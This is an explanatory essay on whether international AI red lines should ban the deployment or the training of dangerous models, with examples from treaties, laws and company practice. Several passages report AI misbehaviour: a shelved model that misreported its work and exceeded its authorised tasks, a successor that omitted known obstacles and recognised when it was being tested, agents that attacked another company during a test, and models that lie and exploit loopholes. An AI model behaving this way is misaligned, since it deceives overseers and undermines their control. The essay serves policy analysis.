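# Deployment Bans and Training Bans for Dangerous AI Behaviours

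## The stages at which a ban can apply

An AI red line is a limit that governments would agree on internationally and that no developer could cross for any reason. Many of the limits under discussion are behavioural red lines, which forbid all AI systems from doing a named thing, whatever their design or purpose. Examples include bans on copying themselves onto other machines without permission and on helping someone build a biological weapon. Only people and states can keep or break an agreement, so a treaty has to turn a rule about what a machine does into a prohibition on something people do. It could ban companies from releasing a model that behaves in the forbidden way, from using it internally, or from creating it.

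A deployment ban prohibits making a model available to anyone outside its developer. A training ban prohibits creating the model, even if nobody ever uses it. Internal use, in which a developer runs a model only for its own work, including AI research, falls between the two. Drafters can choose whether a deployment ban also covers internal use.

### What the red-line proposals forbid

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI separate unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A rule on uses binds people, as the European Union's AI Act does when it limits video surveillance. A rule on behaviours applies to the system, even when a person has asked for help with something legitimate. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, must not spy through webcams even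 if that would help with the task. Russell and his colleagues want a behavioural red line to be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. They acknowledge that some of their nine examples fall short. It is hard to say what counts as advising on weapons of mass destruction, for instance, and countries define defamation differently. They raise no such doubt about another of the nine, a ban on AI systems entering computer systems without authorisation.

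An earlier list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts five meetings since October 2023. The second, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Russell, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The statement sets five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's express approval and help. None should take actions to increase its power unduly, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks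 that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross the other four lines.

The signatories left open who must refrain from what, and when. They called their proposals red lines "in AI development", but asked for governance that would stop breaches by "developed or deployed systems". They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, which would start oversight at training. Yet one purpose they gave for the register was to let governments stem the distribution and operation of dangerous models, which happen later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the 2024 Venice meeting, also covers both development and deployment, requiring developers to show that the systems they "develop or deploy"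 will not cross the lines. Another joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, specifies a remedy for crossing the red line, the mandatory immediate termination of the system and all its copies. This would include copies on the developer's own machines, but it would apply only once the system exists.

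The Global Call for AI Red Lines is also loose about which stages a ban would cover, and more visibly so. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign, which they launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed its call for governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' general explanation refers to prohibiting "development, deployment, and use" together, but their examples cover different stages for different dangers. For cyber-offensive agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, they would prohibit "uncontrolled release", which seems to allow controlled release to vetted partners. They would prohibit the deployment of systems that help build weapons of mass destruction, the development and deployment of systems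 that can replicate themselves without authorisation, and only the development of systems that nobody could shut down after losing control of them. The organisers say that they endorse no specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so it would be unfair to read these examples as draft law. Still, the same conduct by a company could comply with one of these wordings and breach another.

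Company policies vary in the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes frameworks in which a dangerous capability triggers a pause in deployment or stricter information security. The organisers of the Global Call quote a stronger promise from OpenAI to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyber-offensive capability until adequate safeguards and security controls are in place.

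*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most prohibitions on general-purpose AI in these jurisdictions apply to how it is used, and that about half of those prohibitions are in binding law. The study contrasts this with proposals in the international debate to make developers show that a model lacks a dangerous capability before it reaches the market. Leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, that AI must be "developed and used" in line with international law, and called for mandatory testing before deployment. Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect asked in *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) for an authority that would make developers show that their most capable systems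 meet safety requirements, "including for internal deployment", a stage the leaders had not mentioned.

The texts of November 2026 leave open the stage at which a ban should apply. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, the participating states describe frontier models as crossing borders in their "development, deployment and impact". Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a parallel Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that CeSIA thinks the call lacks effective enforcement. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

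### From training run to public download

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and code, repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations performed. During the run, they save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that they can test. Outsiders may notice the data centre, its power supply and perhaps the chip orders, but they cannot tell from these what the model will be able to do, or even whether a given building is training a new model or running an old one for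 customers.

In post-training, the same developer trains the model further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser, often with contractors who write examples and exercises. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. This stage matters for a ban because the model already acts in practice environments and can become good at breaking into computers before its release. Post-training leaves less evidence than pre-training because it can run on the same chips in many shorter runs.

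Testing overlaps with both training and deployment. Developers test checkpoints and finished models, sometimes with outside evaluators or a government institute. The public usually learns the results from the developer's own report, which tends to come out with the release. Occasionally a test also leaves evidence outside the developer's own systems. The leaders who signed the September call wrote of AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and the owner of a computer that such a system has entered may find a record of it in the logs.

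Once the model works, its developer can use it in-house to write software, analyse data or help build the next model. Only employees need to see it. Outsiders find out about it if the company or someone inside tells them.

Under a restricted release, chosen partners or governments can use a model but the public cannot. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted public access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit unknown security vulnerabilities (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, 2026). In June G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). At this stage some people outside the company can run the model and see how it behaves, but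 everyone else relies on announcements and on what the partners are allowed to disclose.

After public release, customers use the model through a product such as a chat application, or through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Anyone can now probe the model's behaviour, but its parameters stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model.

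In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can copy, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. The release is very easy to detect because the model is public, but what people do with their private copies may be invisible.

In practice, these stages overlap and repeat. A company may use a checkpoint internally while post-training continues, and outsiders can do further post-training on an open-weight model. A training ban has to specify whether this further training by outsiders counts as creating a model. If it does not, someone could turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with comparatively little further work.

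### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A model's capability is what it can do when pushed, and its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. To measure a capability for intrusion, testers might give a model hacking tools, switch off its refusals and have it attack a practice network. A break-in proves the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. To measure propensity, they would give the model an ordinary task in which an intrusion would be a shortcut, and count how often it takes the shortcut over many runs. The resulting rate holds for situations like the ones tested.

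The Beijing signatories mixed rules against capabilities with rules against propensities. Three of their five red lines prohibit systems from being "able" to do something, while the line on power seeking prohibits actions. The choice has large consequences for computer intrusion, because a security firm testing a client's defences with consent needs much the same skills as someone breaking in without it. A rule against the capability would therefore ban a highly skilled model that breaks in only with authorisation, while a rule against the propensity would permit it.

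The stage at which a ban applies also affects what is tested. A deployment ban applies to the system customers use, which consists of a model and its safeguards: training to refuse certain requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users. A developer can therefore comply by adding safeguards until the system no longer shows the banned behaviour, even though the underlying model may still be capable of it. A training ban applies to the model itself, so adding filters does not help a developer comply. Refusal training is harder to classify. It changes the model's parameters and is therefore part of the model, but users can sometimes persuade a model not to refuse, and anyone who has the parameters can often remove the refusals with further training.

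Advocates of behavioural red lines tend to want more than simple output filters. The World Economic Forum contributors say that safeguards should be added to a system already designed to stay within the line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, goes further. It distinguishes prohibited uses, where people may not direct a system to do something it may be technically capable of, from prohibited behaviours, where the design itself must constrain the system, even against explicit instructions and deliberate attempts to trick it. Developers would have to prove before deployment that the design does this. The article says that developers of many current language models probably cannot, and would therefore have to redesign them. Although the requirement concerns design, it is checked just before deployment, when the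 model already exists.

### One red line in three clauses

A rule that no AI system may enter computer systems without authorisation could be written as a ban on deployment, internal use or training. A deployment ban might say that "no developer may make available to anyone outside its own organisation an AI system that enters computer systems without authorisation". This covers both restricted and public release. An internal-use ban would add that "no developer may run such a system for its own work". It would need an exception for testing under containment, because otherwise the developer could not lawfully find out whether the clause applied. A training ban might say that "no developer may create a model that is capable of entering computer systems without authorisation". This clause applies to the model rather than the system. Replacing "capable of entering" with "disposed to enter" would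 have the consequences for security firms described above.

| Clause | Forbidden act | Moment of breach | Trace visible outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment ban | Giving outsiders access to the system | The first outsider gains access | A public product, API or download; for restricted release, whatever the partners or the developer disclose |
| Internal-use ban | Running the system for the developer's own work | The first run outside permitted testing | Usually none, unless staff speak or the system intrudes on someone else's computers |
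| Training ban | Creating the model | The first checkpoint that has the forbidden property | Chips, buildings and power use, which look the same for a permitted model |

A developer might break the clause in the last row without knowing it and discover the breach in a test weeks later, because nobody can tell from a training plan exactly what the finished model will do. A drafter can avoid this by forbidding something measurable beforehand, such as a training run above a certain number of FLOP. But a rule about size will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous small ones. The Beijing signatories included both options when they proposed registration above "compute or capability thresholds".

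Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. For each of the three clauses, the checker must establish both that the developer performed the act and that the model or system has the forbidden property. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats much of the work as common to rules on development and deployment, since in either case inspectors must identify which models, code and data a developer used before they can run their tests. The organisers of the Global Call would give the task to an independent technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

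How fast such a body must work depends on breakout time, the time between a party's decision to break an agreement and its possession of the forbidden advantage. Breakout time is shorter under a deployment ban, because a developer may lawfully hold a finished model and needs only to open access to it. If both sides have kept a training ban, a developer that decides to break it must first train the model.

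## The case for banning deployment

Supporters of a deployment ban accept its short breakout time because a model's release is the step that a government can most easily identify, test and stop.

A violation is easier to prove under a deployment ban than under a training ban. A release has a date, a responsible company, terms of service, and customers who can testify that they used the model, so a prosecutor has little to prove beyond the model's behaviour. During training, a developer may save hundreds of checkpoints over several months, and a court would have to decide which one first had the forbidden property, using records that only the developer holds.

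### The release gate and its precedents

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes what he calls release gate regulation. It would build on companies' duty to share the results of their own safety tests with governments. Independent bodies would gradually take over the testing, chiefly the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to examine advanced models. They would need structured access to each model and perhaps its parameters. Regulators would eventually use the results to decide whether to authorise deployment of potentially high-risk models.

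If a model failed, the regulator could order more tests, stronger safeguards around the deployed model, or further post-training on different data. The developer would not have to destroy the model. Belfield proposes that the regulator judge the model together with its safeguards.

Besides the gate, he wants companies to notify the government before their largest training runs, and thinks regulators might eventually have to approve those runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The training rules would apply only above a FLOP threshold, but smaller models would also go through tests before release, so the gate could catch dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

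In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy want the safety institutes themselves to be ready to prohibit unsafe deployments. They compare the assessment of an AI system with an environmental impact assessment, which has consequences only because it can lead to a project being refused. When they wrote, the American institute had no power to prohibit a deployment and tested models by agreement with their developers.

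Randolph and Rotenberg draw their precedents from product safety. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after a few deaths, and the Food and Drug Administration has banned powdered medical gloves. Both products had already been on sale for years, so these examples better support a power to withdraw an AI model than a power to block its release. Randolph and Rotenberg also cite the safety testing of cars, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no official approves a new car before it goes on sale.

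Prescription drugs are a closer match. A company may synthesise a new compound and study it in the laboratory, but it needs permission to test it on volunteers, and it may not sell the drug until the FDA has reviewed the evidence and approved it. A release gate would put a model through much the same stages, with restricted release in place of the trial.

### Testing, repair and withdrawal

Belfield observes that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after deployment. An examiner who checks a system before release can look for the forbidden behaviour itself rather than rely on a proxy such as the FLOP used in training.

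For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The company's evaluations included a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool. Such results are limited evidence because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

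A deployment ban also leaves a failed model available for study. Suppose a developer discovers that its model breaks into other people's computers when doing so shortens a task. To correct the fault, researchers have to reproduce the behaviour, find out what in the training rewarded it, retrain the model and test it again. They need the faulty model for most of this work. Under a strict training ban, the model's existence would already be a breach, so the developer would have a reason to delete it quickly or to avoid tests that might reveal the problem. Drafters could add an exception for repair, but the developer would hold most of the evidence on whether it was repairing the model or improving it.

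If the developer offers the model only through an API, a mistaken decision to allow deployment can be corrected, because the developer can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company could make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. Before the launch, OpenAI said in its statement on the path to Astra that it would at first offer advanced cybersecurity work only to a group of testers. A regulator with power over deployment could order measures like these instead of having to choose between full release and none.

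### How legislators have worded it

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known list of prohibited AI practices. Article 5 mostly prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain AI systems, such as those that manipulate people into harmful decisions. None of the original prohibitions covers the creation of a system. Placing on the market means supplying a system in the Union for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying it for first use, either to a customer or for the supplier's "own use", which matters for the debate on internal use. The ban on use also applies to customers. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, but companies may still build and sell the equipment.

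Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act explicitly exempts research, testing and development before a developer places a system or model on the market or puts it into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Despite this exemption, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks that stem from development, though they are still free to train the models.

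Article 5 lists uses and effects on people, so it would need an amendment to serve as a red line on computer intrusion. The Act's rules on general-purpose models come closer, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use this power against dangers that nobody listed in advance. But providers do not need its permission to release a general-purpose model, so it would usually be acting on a model that people were already using.

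China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, which the April 2023 draft did not do. The measures also regulate training to some extent, since providers of public services must use lawfully obtained training data. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the provider waits for the regulator to accept the filing before it opens the service.

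Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, a system passes the assessment only if it refuses at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. The regulators' main concern is forbidden content, which is much easier to test for than a tendency to break into computers during a long task. Even so, China has applied something close to a release gate across a whole industry. The requirement may not cover a model that only chosen partners can use, because such a model is not obviously a service to the public. A treaty would have to address that gap.

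US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and bar developers who do not take part from deploying such systems commercially. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, which includes restricted and open-weight release but not internal use. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

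The bill's prohibition is weaker than it first appears, because it only requires developers to take part in the tests. A developer whose model did badly could still release it, unless Congress later created a power to block releases. The senators may have meant the programme as a first step towards such a power, since they would have the department draw up options for permanent oversight.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025 when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The deployment clause barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model, with little human involvement,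 that would be a crime if a person committed it. The clause would have covered a model that broke into computers unasked only if there was a real prospect of damage on that scale. The Act also counted some of the developer's own use as deployment.

The clause was later dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments made it similar to SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Supporters of deployment bans can point to many laws that apply when a model is released, but far fewer that forbid a developer to release a model because of what it does.

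### Open-weight models and the timing of the check

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so an order from the Commission to withdraw one would achieve little. This is a serious objection to any law that relies on regulators acting after release, but a weaker one to a law that requires permission before release, because the developer of an open-weight model can wait for permission as easily as any other developer.

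The examiner would have to apply a different test to open-weight releases than to releases through an API. For an API release, the examiner can count the developer's filters and monitoring in the model's favour, but for an open-weight release the examiner has to judge the bare model, after testers have tried to strip out its refusals. The same model might pass for API release and fail for open-weight release. For open weights, a deployment ban therefore needs nearly the same standard as a training ban on capability, although it applies it later.

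Mistaken approvals of open-weight models are also permanent. Suppose that 5% of approved models have a forbidden behaviour that the tests missed, and that these errors are independent. The chance that at least one of ten approved models does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To bring that chance below 5%, examiners would have to reduce the share of faulty approvals to about 0.5%, which is a lot to expect of tests that sample a model's behaviour.

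A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a period of API access before any open-weight release, so that many users could probe the model while the developer could still withdraw it. That would delay open-weight developers, some of whom don't sell access to their models. It would also do little about people who train a forbidden behaviour into an approved model and share the result. Sharing it would breach the ban as a new release, but a government can fine a known company much more easily than it can trace an anonymous upload.

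### Whether a model that cannot be sold is worth training

The harder objection is that a deployment ban leaves the dangerous model with its developer. If the model breaks into computers unasked, it can do so from the developer's own machines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI said in the same statement on Astra that it believed the safeguards on its products would have prevented the attack. If OpenAI is right, its customers had better protection than its testers did, and a ban on release would not have prevented the attack.

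Criminals or a foreign government might also steal the model. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels set out by RAND, a research organisation. At that level, a developer can probably keep out organised cybercriminals and disloyal insiders. A theft could have some of the same effects as an open-weight release.

Supporters of the ban reply that a company will not pay to train a model it cannot sell. If that is right, a deployment ban would achieve much of what a training ban would, without anyone having to inspect a data centre. The reply is plausible because few companies could write off the projected cost of the largest training runs. Belfield expected these runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, and thought that a run possible by 2030 would require cumulative investments in the hundreds of billions.

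A little algebra helps to show when the reply holds. Let C be the cost of training a model, R the income from selling it, and p the probability, as the developer sees it before training, that the model will pass the test for release. Let I be the value of using the model internally, and M the value of any military or other government work that the ban does not cover. Ignoring the timing of payments, the developer will train the model if

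pR + I + M > C.

Without a ban, p is 1. A ban in only one country leaves p at 1 for sales everywhere else, so the reply needs an agreement that covers most of the market. Even then, the ban does not set pR to zero, because the developer decides whether to train before anyone knows how the model will behave. Suppose training costs $10 billion and sales would bring in $30 billion. Even with no internal or military use, the developer would train the model unless it thought the chance of passing was below one in three. If it can repair a model that fails and submit it again, failure may only delay sales, and the chance of passing would have to be even lower to deter it.

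So the claim that a deployment ban removes the reason to train is too strong for an ordinary commercial model. It applies best to a developer that expects its model to fail, for example because the forbidden skill is the product. The ban gives other developers a reason to raise p by choosing training tasks that do not reward intrusion and by testing checkpoints early. This is worthwhile, but those developers will still train large models, and some of the models will have the forbidden behaviour until somebody finds and corrects it.

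Internal use weakens the reply further. OpenAI wrote in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that it gave its staff the model weeks before the launch, and that its developer and marketing teams used it with Codex to turn three hours of camera footage into a promotional video. Savings of that kind would not pay for a frontier training run, but using a model for AI research might. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI set that threshold at the equivalent of giving every one of its researchers a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

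A model that helps build its successor can repay its cost even if the company never sells it, because the company can sell the successor. As models get better at research, internal use becomes more valuable and a deployment ban becomes a weaker deterrent. A ban that also covered internal use would remove this return, but compliance would be much harder to check.

Military demand is a particular problem for a red line on intrusion, because armed forces and intelligence agencies want models that can break into computers. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty could formally close this gap by prohibiting developers from giving access to any outsider, including their own government, but the government could then develop the model itself. Belfield himself proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier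 models in a public-private partnership, and a project with public money would not need to recover its costs from customers. The economic reply concerns companies that must satisfy investors, and has little force against a state that wants the forbidden capability for itself.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

No government has yet blocked the release of a frontier model, but on 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved one of its own, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,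 said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 supports several parts of the case for a deployment ban. OpenAI found the fault by testing an existing model. The fault was a propensity to exceed its authority, which is close to the behaviour that a red line on intrusion would forbid, since such a model may well enter systems without permission. OpenAI also accepted some commercial cost, as it had expected to build the model into ChatGPT and Codex and announced the decision shortly before its annual developer conference.

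After scrapping the release, OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, which is the product of pre-training, for further training. On 17 November, fifty days after the announcement, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not say whether the new model came from the same base. If it did, the episode followed the path Belfield describes, in which a developer trains a failed model further and sells the improved version. OpenAI would then have lost less than two months of sales, and a company that expected so small a loss would have little reason to give up training. If OpenAI started from a different base, it lost more by scrapping GPT-6.1, but it still released a more capable successor.

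Bloomberg reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems that autumn and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. By then the company had disclosed a series of incidents in which test versions of its technology reached outside platforms. A deployment ban would not have required the pause or the internet restriction.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay improved the model. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated the same day as the launch. In the passages thezvi quotes, it says that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what its developer and users intend. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A similar fault in reports to users was one of the reasons OpenAI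 had shelved GPT-6.1. Because the passages compare the new models with GPT-6 Astra, they do not show how much OpenAI had corrected since September. thezvi also notes that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

The card also has a section on internal deployment, and thezvi reports that OpenAI had been using the GPT-6.2 models in-house under controls similar to those for customers. Jain had attributed the September decision to OpenAI's high bar for models that reach users. That explanation doesn't cover what OpenAI's own staff could do with GPT-6.1 after the company had judged it unfit for outside users.

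OpenAI set the standard in September and judged in November that the new model met it. If the law required approval before release, someone outside the company would have to do both. The regulator would need to specify in advance how often, and in what kinds of task, a model may exceed its authority before the regulator must refuse permission. None of the laws and bills described above contains such a figure for an AI agent. Without one, two governments could sign the same deployment ban and disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra complied with it.

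## The case for banning training

If a regulator blocks a model's release, the company still has the model. Supporters of a training ban think a sufficiently dangerous model is a hazard from the day it exists, so a government that waits until release to intervene acts too late.

### Why training is hard to reverse

In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that training is much less reversible than use unless security is strong. A developer can stop outsiders from misusing a model through its public API by taking the model off the API, and it can end the risks of internal use by having its staff stop using the model. But if the developer stops training, the model's parameters, or weights, are still on its servers, and anyone who steals them can run the model elsewhere.

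Deleting the model prevents its theft only if the developer deletes every copy before a thief takes one. A large developer keeps backups and many checkpoints, and outsiders cannot confirm that all of them are gone. The developer may have spent billions of dollars on the model and want to keep it for another attempt, as OpenAI reportedly did with the base of GPT-6.1 Astra. Deletion also does not erase what the engineers learned. METR counts algorithmic secrets among the things worth stealing, since a thief could use them to train another model.

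David Janků makes a similar case in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, citing the leak of Meta's LLaMA model as proof that dangerous models could escape from their developers. The example is weaker than he suggests, because Meta had already sent LLaMA's parameters to approved researchers outside the company when somebody posted them online in 2023. A deployment ban that covered restricted release would have prevented the leak. The leak is good evidence of how fast parameters spread after they leave a company, but it doesn't help much in judging how easily a thief could get at a model kept inside one.

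METR wants developers to test their models earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wants them to forecast what their next model will be able to do, avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle, and secure their existing models before training stronger ones. METR does not itself ask for a ban on training, and a company that followed all this advice could go on training frontier models.

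The theft argument also supports a wider ban than many supporters of behavioural red lines want. Someone who steals a model that breaks into computers is after its skill, and can change its behaviour with further training. A model with the same skill that never intrudes without permission would be about as useful to the thief. So if theft is the reason for the ban, the ban has to apply to capability, not propensity alone, and include the well-behaved models that security firms would like to buy.

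### Systems too dangerous to exist

Theft is a secondary worry at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its technical governance team draft a treaty against systems that they think would be dangerous in anyone's hands, including the developer's. By artificial superintelligence they mean an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

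Supporters of a training ban start from how little developers understand their own models. No one can determine a model's goals by inspecting its parameters, or edit the parameters to give it a chosen goal. Current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Developers can notice these faults and try again, but they might not get a second try with a system that could defeat every attempt to stop it. Much of the case for a deployment ban depends on a cycle of testing, failure and repair, which would then be useless.

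This argument is weakest in moving from present faults to future catastrophe, because nobody has direct evidence for that step. Scher and colleagues rely instead on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such figures are guesses, but Scher and colleagues do not need them to be accurate, because they think even a 10% risk would justify a ban. They point out that governments insist on strict precautions in the nuclear industry against risks hundreds of times less likely.

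Supporters of a training ban also make an argument about enforcement that does not depend on predicting extinction. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe when someone runs it, governments have to control the running of models (inference) as well as their training, which would take far more invasive measures. The same applies to a model that can do AI research by itself, because its discoveries could make up for limits on hardware. If governments act before such models are trained, they can leave most uses of existing AI alone.

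Scher and colleagues also want governments to act before a dangerous model seems close. They think nobody can reliably tell when that is, and that each year of delay spreads AI chips more widely and gives states more reason to build secret facilities. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, likewise urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

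A model that breaks into computers unasked is not a superintelligence, and people would have time to respond to most intrusions. The claim that a model is dangerous just by existing applies to this red line only in the extreme case where the model could use its hacking skill to escape its developer permanently. In less extreme cases, the argument for a training ban has to rest on the risk that someone steals the model and on what the model might do inside the company.

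### What nobody can know before the run

The main difficulty with a training ban is that it has to specify what developers must avoid before they do it. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training based on what the finished system can do, but they rejected the idea because no one can confidently predict a system's capabilities before it is trained.

Researchers can predict a model's average performance fairly well. As developers use more computation, models' text prediction improves at a regular rate, which engineers call a scaling law, and their scores on many tests rise too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that some researchers distrust this pattern as a guide to risk because it is only an empirical regularity. Even a perfect forecast of average performance would not show whether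 a particular model will get round a password when that is the quickest way to finish a job. That depends largely on which tasks the developer sets and which behaviour the developer rewards in post-training, and sometimes on details that seemed unimportant at the time.

A model's capabilities are easier to predict than its propensities. A developer that trains a large model on a lot of software can expect the model to become good at finding flaws in it, but it is much harder to predict whether the model will use that skill without permission.

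Drafters can avoid the problem by basing the ban on something else. They could punish the developer after a bad result, forbid training for a bad purpose, limit the size of the training run, or have inspectors test the model during training.

### Punishing the result

A treaty could forbid the creation of a model with the banned behaviour and make the developer liable whatever it knew or intended. Lawyers call this strict liability, and many legal systems apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. It makes some sense here because the developer knows more about its training than anyone else, and being liable for unexpected behaviour gives it a reason to choose training tasks carefully and to stop early.

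The strength of that reason depends on the chance of punishment. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that a run will produce the forbidden behaviour and, if it does, a 25% chance that anyone will prove it. The expected cost of a $10 billion fine is then 0.2 × 0.25 × $10 billion, or $500 million. A company that hopes to earn $20 billion from the model would take the risk. Governments can raise the fine, but only up to what the company can pay. They can also try to detect more breaches, but the developer holds most of the evidence and gains by not looking for it.

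A developer pays a fine, however large, only after the model exists, and by then someone may have stolen a copy. A penalty after the fact would be useless against the kind of system that MIRI fears.

### Forbidding the purpose

The United Kingdom has made it a crime to create an AI model for generating child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* amends the Sexual Offences Act 2003 to prohibit making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating these images, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence covers a model's parameters and a website that runs the model for others. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

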